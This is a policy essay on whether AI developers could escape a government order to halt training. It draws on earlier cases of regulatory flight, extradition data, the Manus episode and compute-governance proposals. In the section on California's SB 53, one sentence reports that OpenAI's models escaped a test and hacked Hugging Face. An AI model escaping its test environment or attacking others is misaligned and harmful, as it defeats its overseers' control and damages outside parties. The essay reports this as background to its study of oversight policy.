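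Host states' cooperation made less difference than one might expect. The United States got results against PartyGaming, PokerStars and Binance without any host state first handing over a founder, and Gibraltar's operators went to court to stop the British licensing law. Conversely, Dutch cooperation from 1974 did not close Caroline for good. Cooperation matters more when a state wants to imprison someone, as the contrast between Bankman-Fried and Zhao shows.

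Some states had the power to act but were unwilling to accept the consequences, as with the United States over swaps and Britain over Sealand. Unwillingness does not explain other cases, most clearly China's ban on bitcoin mining. China gave up the world's largest mining industry and still had no power over the miners who left. The United States also went to some trouble to convict Cohen, but his company stayed open. Unwillingness is hard to test as an explanation, because the best evidence that a state was willing to act is usually that it did.

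### The firms that left quietly

A firm that moves abroad and hears nothing more from its home state leaves almost no court or press records, so it is unlikely to appear in a table like the one above.

If 33 more firms had left without anyone recording it, and no state had punished or licensed any of them, the share of cases in which a state did so would fall from 7 in 17 (41 per cent) to 7 in 50 (14 per cent). But if 20 of those 33 had turned away their old customers for fear of prosecution, the activity would have stopped in 26 of the 50 cases (52 per cent), compared with 35 per cent in the table. Unrecorded departures could therefore make states look either more or less effective than they are, depending on how many of those firms the law deterred.

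Australia publishes figures that include firms it did not pursue. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) acts against offshore gambling sites that serve Australians illegally. ACMA's *FIFA Women’s World Cup gambling crackdown results released* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 200 offshore services around the 2023 tournament and investigated the 21 that appeared to target Australians directly. It found that 18 had broken the law. Three withdrew from Australia, and internet providers blocked the websites of the other 15. The three that withdrew were 17 per cent of the services in breach and 1.5 per cent of those reviewed, although many of the 200 may have had few Australian customers to give up.

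Withdrawals have also become rarer. ACMA (2021) counted 144 services that had left Australia since the agency gained wider powers in 2017, and 279 blocked websites. By April 2024, more than 220 services had left and the agency had blocked over 900 sites. ACMA (2025) still put departures at around 220, and a later count in Mediaweek gives just over 225, with 1,564 sites blocked. The operators most easily persuaded seem to have left early.

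The agency also reported in 2021 that traffic to the ten most popular blocked sites had fallen by 95 per cent. That figure does not count players who followed a casino to a new address. According to ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026), internet providers blocked 187 websites in three months, including alternate sites set up to get round earlier blocks. Twenty of the addresses began with the name of one casino, Wonaco.

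### Larger studies of crypto firms and traders

Studies that measure a whole market avoid some of this bias, because they count activity whether or not anyone was prosecuted. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines where businesses launched initial coin offerings between 2014 and 2021. In July 2017 the SEC, the American securities regulator, implied in a report on a token scheme called the DAO that many such offerings were subject to securities law. After the report, Europe gained about 14 offerings a month relative to seven other regions. The gain falls to about 6 without the countries best known for welcoming crypto firms, such as Switzerland and Malta.

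The evidence that these offerings came from the United States is weaker. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America, they found a slight relative gain rather than a loss. Europe's share of all offerings rose modestly, from 43 to 50 per cent. China banned coin offerings only two months after the SEC's report, so some of the growth in Europe may have come from there. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the SEC caused the change, and they note that a project's recorded location may be only its legal address.

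Studies of trading have found even less movement across borders. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2020) tested the common warning that regulation drives crypto trading abroad. They collected dozens of new rules, enforcement actions and court decisions from China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and looked for unusual changes in bitcoin and ether trading around each one. They found essentially no effect on trading, either in the country that acted or worldwide (*The Dog that Didn’t Bark*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). However, the margins of error were wide, and a test of trading around each event could miss a slow departure like the one from Stockholm.

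*Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (2026) found that the EU's crypto rules moved trading in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, from some exchanges to others but hardly changed the total. Regulators who watched only the exchanges that lost business could have mistaken the shift for a fall in overall trading.

### How often extradition works

Nobody seems to have published a success rate for American extradition requests. For *Defending core values*, Efrat and Newman obtained records of 5,241 people extradited to the United States between 2003 and 2015, but not the number of people the United States had requested. More than three-fifths of those extradited came from Colombia, Canada and Mexico. In the paper's main models, a country with an extradition treaty sent four to five times as many people as a similar country without one. Countries with better human rights records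 sent fewer.

In November 2000 the Justice Department had about 2,500 open cases for fugitives believed to be abroad, including requests up to 27 years old, according to USDOJ/OIG's *Review of the Office of International Affairs' Role in the International Extradition* (2002). The inspector general examined 58 files and judged that officials could have done more in 34 of them. Many cases had stayed open through inattention, which suggests that some fugitives remained free as much because of an overworked office as because of their host state.

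The European Union keeps better records. Its members surrender suspects to one another under the European arrest warrant, which largely removes governments from the decision and, for 32 categories of serious offence, does not require the act to be a crime in both countries. Even so, Efrat and Newman calculated an average surrender rate of only 57 per cent for 2005 to 2011. The European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025) shows that about 58 per cent of arrests led to surrender in 2023. People who did not consent to surrender waited 60 days on average for a decision.

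In 408 of the 1,054 refusals in 2023, the person did not go free, because the country holding them agreed to carry out the sentence itself. Only 54 refusals were for lack of dual criminality, meaning that the act was not a crime in the country holding the person. But most of the warrants concerned offences such as theft, drug dealing and fraud, which are crimes everywhere in the EU. Dual criminality would probably matter more for a founder whose business was legal in the host state.

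## AI companies and training runs that have already moved

Few AI developers are known to have moved a company abroad, though some have threatened to leave over new laws or kept products out of some markets. The best-documented case is Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. The American company Meta then bought it, but China made Meta undo the purchase, although Manus no longer had customers in China. Chinese developers have also trained models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use American chips that the United States would not let them import.

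### Threats to leave the EU and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. That September the company announced an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

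The final Act set separate duties for general-purpose models, which were lighter than those for high-risk systems. OpenAI had lobbied for such changes, but other companies and some European governments had too, so it is hard to tell whether Altman's remark made any difference.

OpenAI could not have escaped the EU AI Act by moving its offices, because the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market. Altman was threatening to give up European customers, which would not have affected OpenAI's training runs in the United States.

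California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that leaving would not help them, because it applied to any developer that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so we don't know whether developers would have left.

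A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic, another large developer, both stayed in San Francisco. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too. But in August 2026, after its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Developers who want to avoid such laws also have fewer American states to move to, because New York and Illinois have passed their own rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

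### Products withheld from Europeans

Companies have carried out smaller threats to withhold or delay products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. When it published the models that September, the licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay its AI features for iPhones in the EU because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and it released them there in spring 2025.

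Italy's data protection authority went further in March 2023 and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and controls, and restored the service about four weeks later. Like the bookmakers that took out British licences, OpenAI changed its conduct to keep its customers.

A developer's own government can also restrict foreigners' access to a product. According to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in 2026 to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models with strong hacking abilities, but the Commerce Department later rescinded the order.

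In all these cases, the developer could keep building models while some people lost access to them. Withholding a product is therefore little evidence of whether a developer would move its research to avoid a ban on the research itself.

### Manus' move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human input. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, built it in Beijing and Wuhan and released it in March 2025. The Decoder reports that the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after a funding round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The company announced the move in July 2025. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that the company also cut its Chinese workforce to core technical staff and stopped offering its service in China.

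The company may have moved to escape American rules more than Chinese ones. The United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury was reportedly examining Benchmark's investment. A Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that a Chinese one could not. Gordon (2026) suggests both motives in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*, but neither is confirmed.

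On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it had bought Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and said the start-up would close its remaining operations in China. Manus had already moved abroad, but the sale also transferred Chinese-built technology to an American company. Chinese officials soon said they would review the sale.

### How China reversed the sale

Several Chinese agencies, including the commerce ministry and the competition authority, began examining Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March the government barred two of Manus' founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, announced that the state's foreign investment reviewers had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the announcement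 as a single line.

Foreign investment reviews usually deal with money coming into a country, and Manus was by then based in Singapore. Chinese regulators' authority over the sale seems to have depended on where people had built the product. According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, they could claim that authority because the work had taken place in Beijing and Wuhan.

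Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law. Undoing it looked difficult because the purchase appeared to have closed already. Manus' employees had joined Meta's AI team, its investors had received their money, and Meta had put the technology into some of its products.

Meta complied anyway. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told Meta staff to stop using the agent, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion towards buying the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August a person close to Manus told Caixin that earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HongShan, were buying it back for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Manus arranged to delete data that some of its users had created since the day of the sale, and became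 independent again on 1 September.

China's first known restriction on the founders came about eight months after Manus announced its move, and the order to undo the sale came between nine and ten months after the announcement. Both intervals are far shorter than the median of almost six years in the older cases.

### What China could reach and what it left alone

China had an advantage over the home states in most of those cases because two of the founders were on its territory. It could keep them there without asking Singapore to extradite anyone, much as the United States could hold Zhao once he had flown to Seattle. China could also put pressure on the earlier investors, since Tencent and the others do most of their business there. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but the company earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. Meta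 may have valued that income more than Manus.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much each of these pressures mattered. If the founders had stayed in Singapore, China could still have put pressure on Meta and the investors, but it would have had less power over the people whose skills Meta wanted. Manus is still an exception to the pattern in the older cases, where states mostly got results against firms that needed customers in those states.

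China did not make Manus move back. Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported on 3 December that the company was still in Singapore, with just over 100 staff. China had lifted the exit restrictions on Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, by early October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* reported that Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million that month from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

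The company has also begun to return to the Chinese market. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that in September Manus advertised for people to build products for customers in China. Xiao has since registered a new company in Beijing that he wholly owns. 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* adds that Manus had not disclosed how it and Meta divided their intellectual property. Although China reversed the change of ownership, Meta's engineers still have the knowledge they gained from working with Manus staff.

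The order may change what other founders do. Duncan Clark, a consultant who advised the Chinese company Alibaba in its early years, said they would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Gordon thinks some may set up abroad from the beginning, which would leave less within China's control. China is also considering adding AI agent technology to its list of restricted exports, according to a Financial Times report relayed by RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026).

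### Chinese models trained in South-East Asia

Chinese developers can move a training run abroad without moving the company. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could generally still rent the same chips in another country for ordinary commercial work. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were among the companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, usually ones owned by non-Chinese firms.

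A developer in Hangzhou could rent a thousand Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Its engineers would send the training data there, run the training from China and copy the finished model back as a set of files. The chips would never enter China. Large datasets can be awkward to send over the internet, and in June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Bitcoin miners had to ship their machines when they left China, but a developer that rents only has to move data. However, the developer depends on the data centre's owner, who may want to keep buying American chips.

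American policy on these data centres changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies had to comply. At the same time, it warned that a company might need a licence if it knew its chips abroad would train models for Chinese military or weapons use, but this warning did not cover most commercial training.

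In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. This could give Chinese developers less reason to go abroad. That month the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the government control remote access to chips as well as their export. The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

Chinese developers seldom disclose where they train their models, so it is uncertain how much of the training takes place abroad. These cases show that a developer can put a training run under another country's law while its staff stay at home. They do not show whether a home state could stop the work, because China had not banned it.

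### No known departures over safety rules in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American officials were discussing powers to stop dangerous AI systems, and the largest developers tried to influence the terms. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order to speed up work on safety audits and an emergency shutoff, according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026).

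Anthropic replied to Governor Gavin Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that posed a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose (*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, 2026). Neither company is known to have told the state that it would leave.

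OpenAI faced a more direct challenge in Florida, where the attorney general asked a court in late September to bar it from developing new models until it had safeguards approved by a third party. *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an article sympathetic to the motion in the conservative outlet TheBlaze, reports that existing models could stay in use.

A search of news from October to early December 2026 found no developer that had moved abroad, or threatened to, because of a pause, a safety law or an official order. This is weak evidence that developers would stay if a state ordered them to stop training. The Californian proposals were not yet law, so companies still had more to gain from shaping them than from leaving. A developer might also have rented chips in another country without making the news.

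## Which lessons apply to an order to halt AI training

A government could probably stop a large training run on its own territory within weeks, because it can reach the chips, buildings and electricity that the developer needs. It would have much less power over a developer that had found all of these abroad. Delay would also do more harm than it did in the older cases, because a late fine does not remove a model that the developer has already trained, whereas a bookmaker that gives up its customers after six years at least stops taking their bets.

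### Orders and proposals up to December 2026

By early December 2026 no government appears to have ordered an AI developer to stop training. The closest any came was on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that order did not cover training. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the department gave no specific details of its security concern. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time.

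Other federal measures were weaker. A June framework let the government review models before release only if developers agreed, and gave it no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September was also voluntary, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026).

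Two companion bills in Congress would go much further, pausing the training of any system that uses more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee after the November elections. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced one of them, was still demanding a pause on 2 December.

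A California state report of 16 November proposed letting officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the legislature would first have to create the power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Florida had asked for a court order against OpenAI, but no ruling was known.

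On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had voluntarily postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also asked for federal legislation, because voluntary measures would not bind every company.

### What each earlier method would do to a training run

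Police could arrest staff who ignored a halt order while still in the country, and the government might stop others from leaving, as China did with two of Manus' founders. Once they had left, dual criminality would protect them from extradition in any country that allowed the training. Unlike Zhao, who had an American business to protect, a researcher whose project has no customers would have little reason to come back. A law based on nationality, like Italy's on surrogacy, would miss many of the people involved. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Some of them will have become American citizens, but others could return to their home countries.

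The United States hurt offshore bookmakers by blocking bettors' payments. A training run earns nothing until it is finished, so a government would have to block the money spent on chips, electricity and wages instead. That money is easy to find while it is in domestic banks. PartyGaming's retreat suggests that a listed company would comply early, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. A foreign government that paid for the run itself would not depend on American banks or shareholders.

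Britain's ban on supplying pirate radio ships is a better model because it does not depend on customers. Radio Caroline could get diesel and food from the Netherlands, but few companies can provide tens of thousands of advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips, components and users through the supply chain so that governments can detect a forbidden training run before it ends.

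Cutting off customers was the most effective measure in the older cases, but it would be less useful than the other measures against a new training run. It would threaten the developer's sales of existing products and future sales of the new model, but the developer could still use the new model internally, in research to build the next one. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in such research, according to Phillips.

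Licensing worked on British bookmakers because it let them keep their business. A permanent ban on training offers a developer nothing similar, but a temporary halt could. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests one such halt, in which the government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to outside customers. The companies would keep earning revenue but could not train new frontier models. The group admits that companies could prepare training data in advance and that their staff would still find ways to run models more cheaply.

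An order would also have to define training broadly. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) point out that most of the computing power used for research goes into experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. A ban on only the final training run would let most of this research continue.

### Why reaching a developer late might not be enough

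A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training produces many copies on different machines. A developer might delete all of them and still be unable to prove it to another government.

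Running a model also takes far less equipment than training it. According to Barnett, a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a model exists, a government has to control how people use it as well as who can train another. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats limits on training models, running them and modifying them after training as separate capacities that a government may need.

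Courts might act too late. Terraform collapsed while the American securities regulator was still arguing with it over documents. California's proposal would partly address this by putting the order into effect before the court hearing, but that would not help if a dangerous model had already left the state.

A halt might also need almost complete compliance, which is the most demanding form of Kerr's point. Britain can tolerate some unlicensed gambling sites, but if a halt is meant to prevent a system that could cause a catastrophe anywhere, a single completed training run could defeat it.

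Host states may also have stronger motives than Gibraltar, which wanted tax revenue and jobs from bookmakers. A government might want an advanced AI system for its army or its whole economy. China is the obvious candidate, though the evidence about its aims is mixed. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to apply AI across many industries, not to build artificial general intelligence. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed some sales. But Chinese companies such as Alibaba say they want to build superintelligence, and the government might become more interested if an experienced American team offered to move its work there.

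### What a developer would struggle to replace abroad

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for their computing power. An American order to a handful of cloud companies would therefore stop most large training runs by American developers, wherever their managers lived. A smaller country that ordered a halt would not have this advantage, since its developers may already rent their chips abroad.

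New chips are also hard to get without American help. According to Barnett, a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and rely on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. Huawei is China's main alternative, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory, a key component, as China could supply.

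The largest sites are hard to hide. In November 2026, the biggest was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which relies on satellite images, building permits and company statements. About four-fifths of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between about 740 and 1,450 MW.

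Outside observers can do this without the power to inspect, though Cambridge's researchers could not do the same with Chinese bitcoin miners. But sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and Epoch AI estimates that its *AI data centers* covers only 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Satellite images do not show whether a data centre is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Governments would need access to the site or to its owner's records to find out.

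Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what a host state could offer without American chips. It has 170 MW of power and as much computing capacity as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power capacity but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, so Huawei's chips appear to need far more electricity for the same work. Horinger could still train a powerful model, though much more slowly than the largest American sites.

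A developer could also build a new data centre abroad. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives the home state time to intervene if it controls the chips. Barnett warns that this advantage is shrinking, because the number of advanced chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and researchers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

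### How past delays compare with the length of a training run

Frontier developers have been training their models for longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods and still finish at the same time. The median enforcement lag in the older cases was almost six years, which would leave time for seven nine-month runs in a row. Even China's unusually fast action against Manus' founders took nearly as long as one run.

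Training methods also improve while a government waits. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that rate continued and each run took equally long, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and fewer than 200 after the median lag. The rate may not last that long, and a halt that covered research would probably slow it. Still, chip controls become less useful the longer a government relies on them alone.

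Inspectors might have little time before a training run reaches the threshold in the congressional bills, 10^25 operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about three days. Even 1,000 would reach it in less than ten months, so regulators would have to watch much smaller sites than New Carlisle.

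The delays in the older cases may still overstate how long a halt order would take to work. Most of that time passed before the government took decisive action, whereas a halt order would itself be decisive action. Once the United States acted, it stopped Allan Weiner's pirate station within days and BetonSports' American business within weeks. Anthropic suspended its two models within three days of the Commerce Department's order, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) shows. A government can expect similar speed from a company whose staff, money and machines are still within its reach.

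### A hypothetical halt order from day 0 to month 24

Suppose that state A, home to the main chip designers and cloud companies, orders a developer to stop a training run on day 0. The run has just begun and needs 100,000 chips for nine months. The developer rents the chips from a cloud company in A. Some of the developer's staff want to start again in state B, which allows the training and refuses to extradite them.

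| Means | By month 1 | By month 6 | By month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to suppliers | The run in A stops, and suppliers in A stop dealing with the group | The group can use only chips already in B or from other suppliers | B may have a new data centre, but filling it with chips is difficult |
| Blocking payments | Banks in A freeze the developer's money | Investors with business in A withdraw | Little further effect if B's government is paying |
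| Arrests and travel bans | Staff still in A cannot leave | Trials may start in A, but not for those in B | Police may catch someone who travels |
| Denying customers | No direct effect on the run | The developer may cut ties with the group to protect its sales | A can keep the new model off its market but cannot stop its use in B |
| A licence to resume safely | Some staff decide to wait | Some of the group may come back | The developer may be training lawfully under supervision |

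The original run needed 900,000 chip-months (100,000 chips for nine months). If the group gets 50,000 equally fast chips in B and starts at the end of month 3, it needs 18 months and finishes at the end of month 21. With 25,000 chips, it needs 36 months and finishes at the end of month 39. Better training methods would shorten both times, but A gains a lot by limiting the chip supply early, even if it cannot cut off the supply.

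A can use the extra time to negotiate with B. B's cooperation would matter more than host states' cooperation did in most of the older cases, because B could stop the group in a day by closing the data centre. If the training run finishes before B acts, A has to persuade B to control every copy of the model, and neither government could easily check that B had succeeded.

### Would flight make a national halt futile?

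Some campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also argue that developers would move abroad. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a national ban on new data centres because American companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. They add that the companies could also improve their methods and use the data centres they already have. They cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from perhaps $43,000 in 2019.

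The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely because it would push research underground and into countries with looser safety rules. Safety researchers at home would also be able to test their ideas only on older models. On this view, the state that ordered the halt would lose the research and its influence over how others did it.

Competition from abroad strengthens this case. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a ranking in Stanford University's AI Index, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). If Chinese developers can catch up quickly, an American halt might achieve little even if nobody left the country. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* applies this argument to hacking tools and concludes that "unilateral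 disarmament does not work".

The AI Futures Project disagrees. It thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation, and that this would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models, and could steal American models and methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. If that is right, the small gap between the two countries is partly a result of American progress, and does not show how fast China would advance alone. The group would also let the United States relax its limits if China sped up.

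Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the quality of a large model depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and that the American advantage in chips therefore carries over to models. A team that left the United States would lose that advantage unless its new host already had a large stock of advanced chips.

Many supporters of a pause accept that one country cannot do it alone. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. Barnett also thinks that lasting restraint has to be global, with inspections that rival governments trust. Leahy and Alfour also want an international ban, but they think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own. They object to a data-centre ban because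 it gives up useful technology without forbidding the dangerous system.

The day after the June order forced Anthropic to cut off foreigners, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and advertised that no border could restrict access to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a direct response. But Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the episode shows that users had an alternative, as American poker players had PokerStars after PartyGaming left, but not that any training moved.

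The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the argument about foreign competitors more than the one about developers moving abroad. A developer that left the United States would have to replace most of its chips, while a Chinese competitor already has its own. An American halt could still delay the most advanced systems by months or longer. That delay would be valuable if the government used it to develop safeguards or reach an agreement with China. To prevent such systems permanently, a government would need other countries to stop too, even if none of its own developers left.
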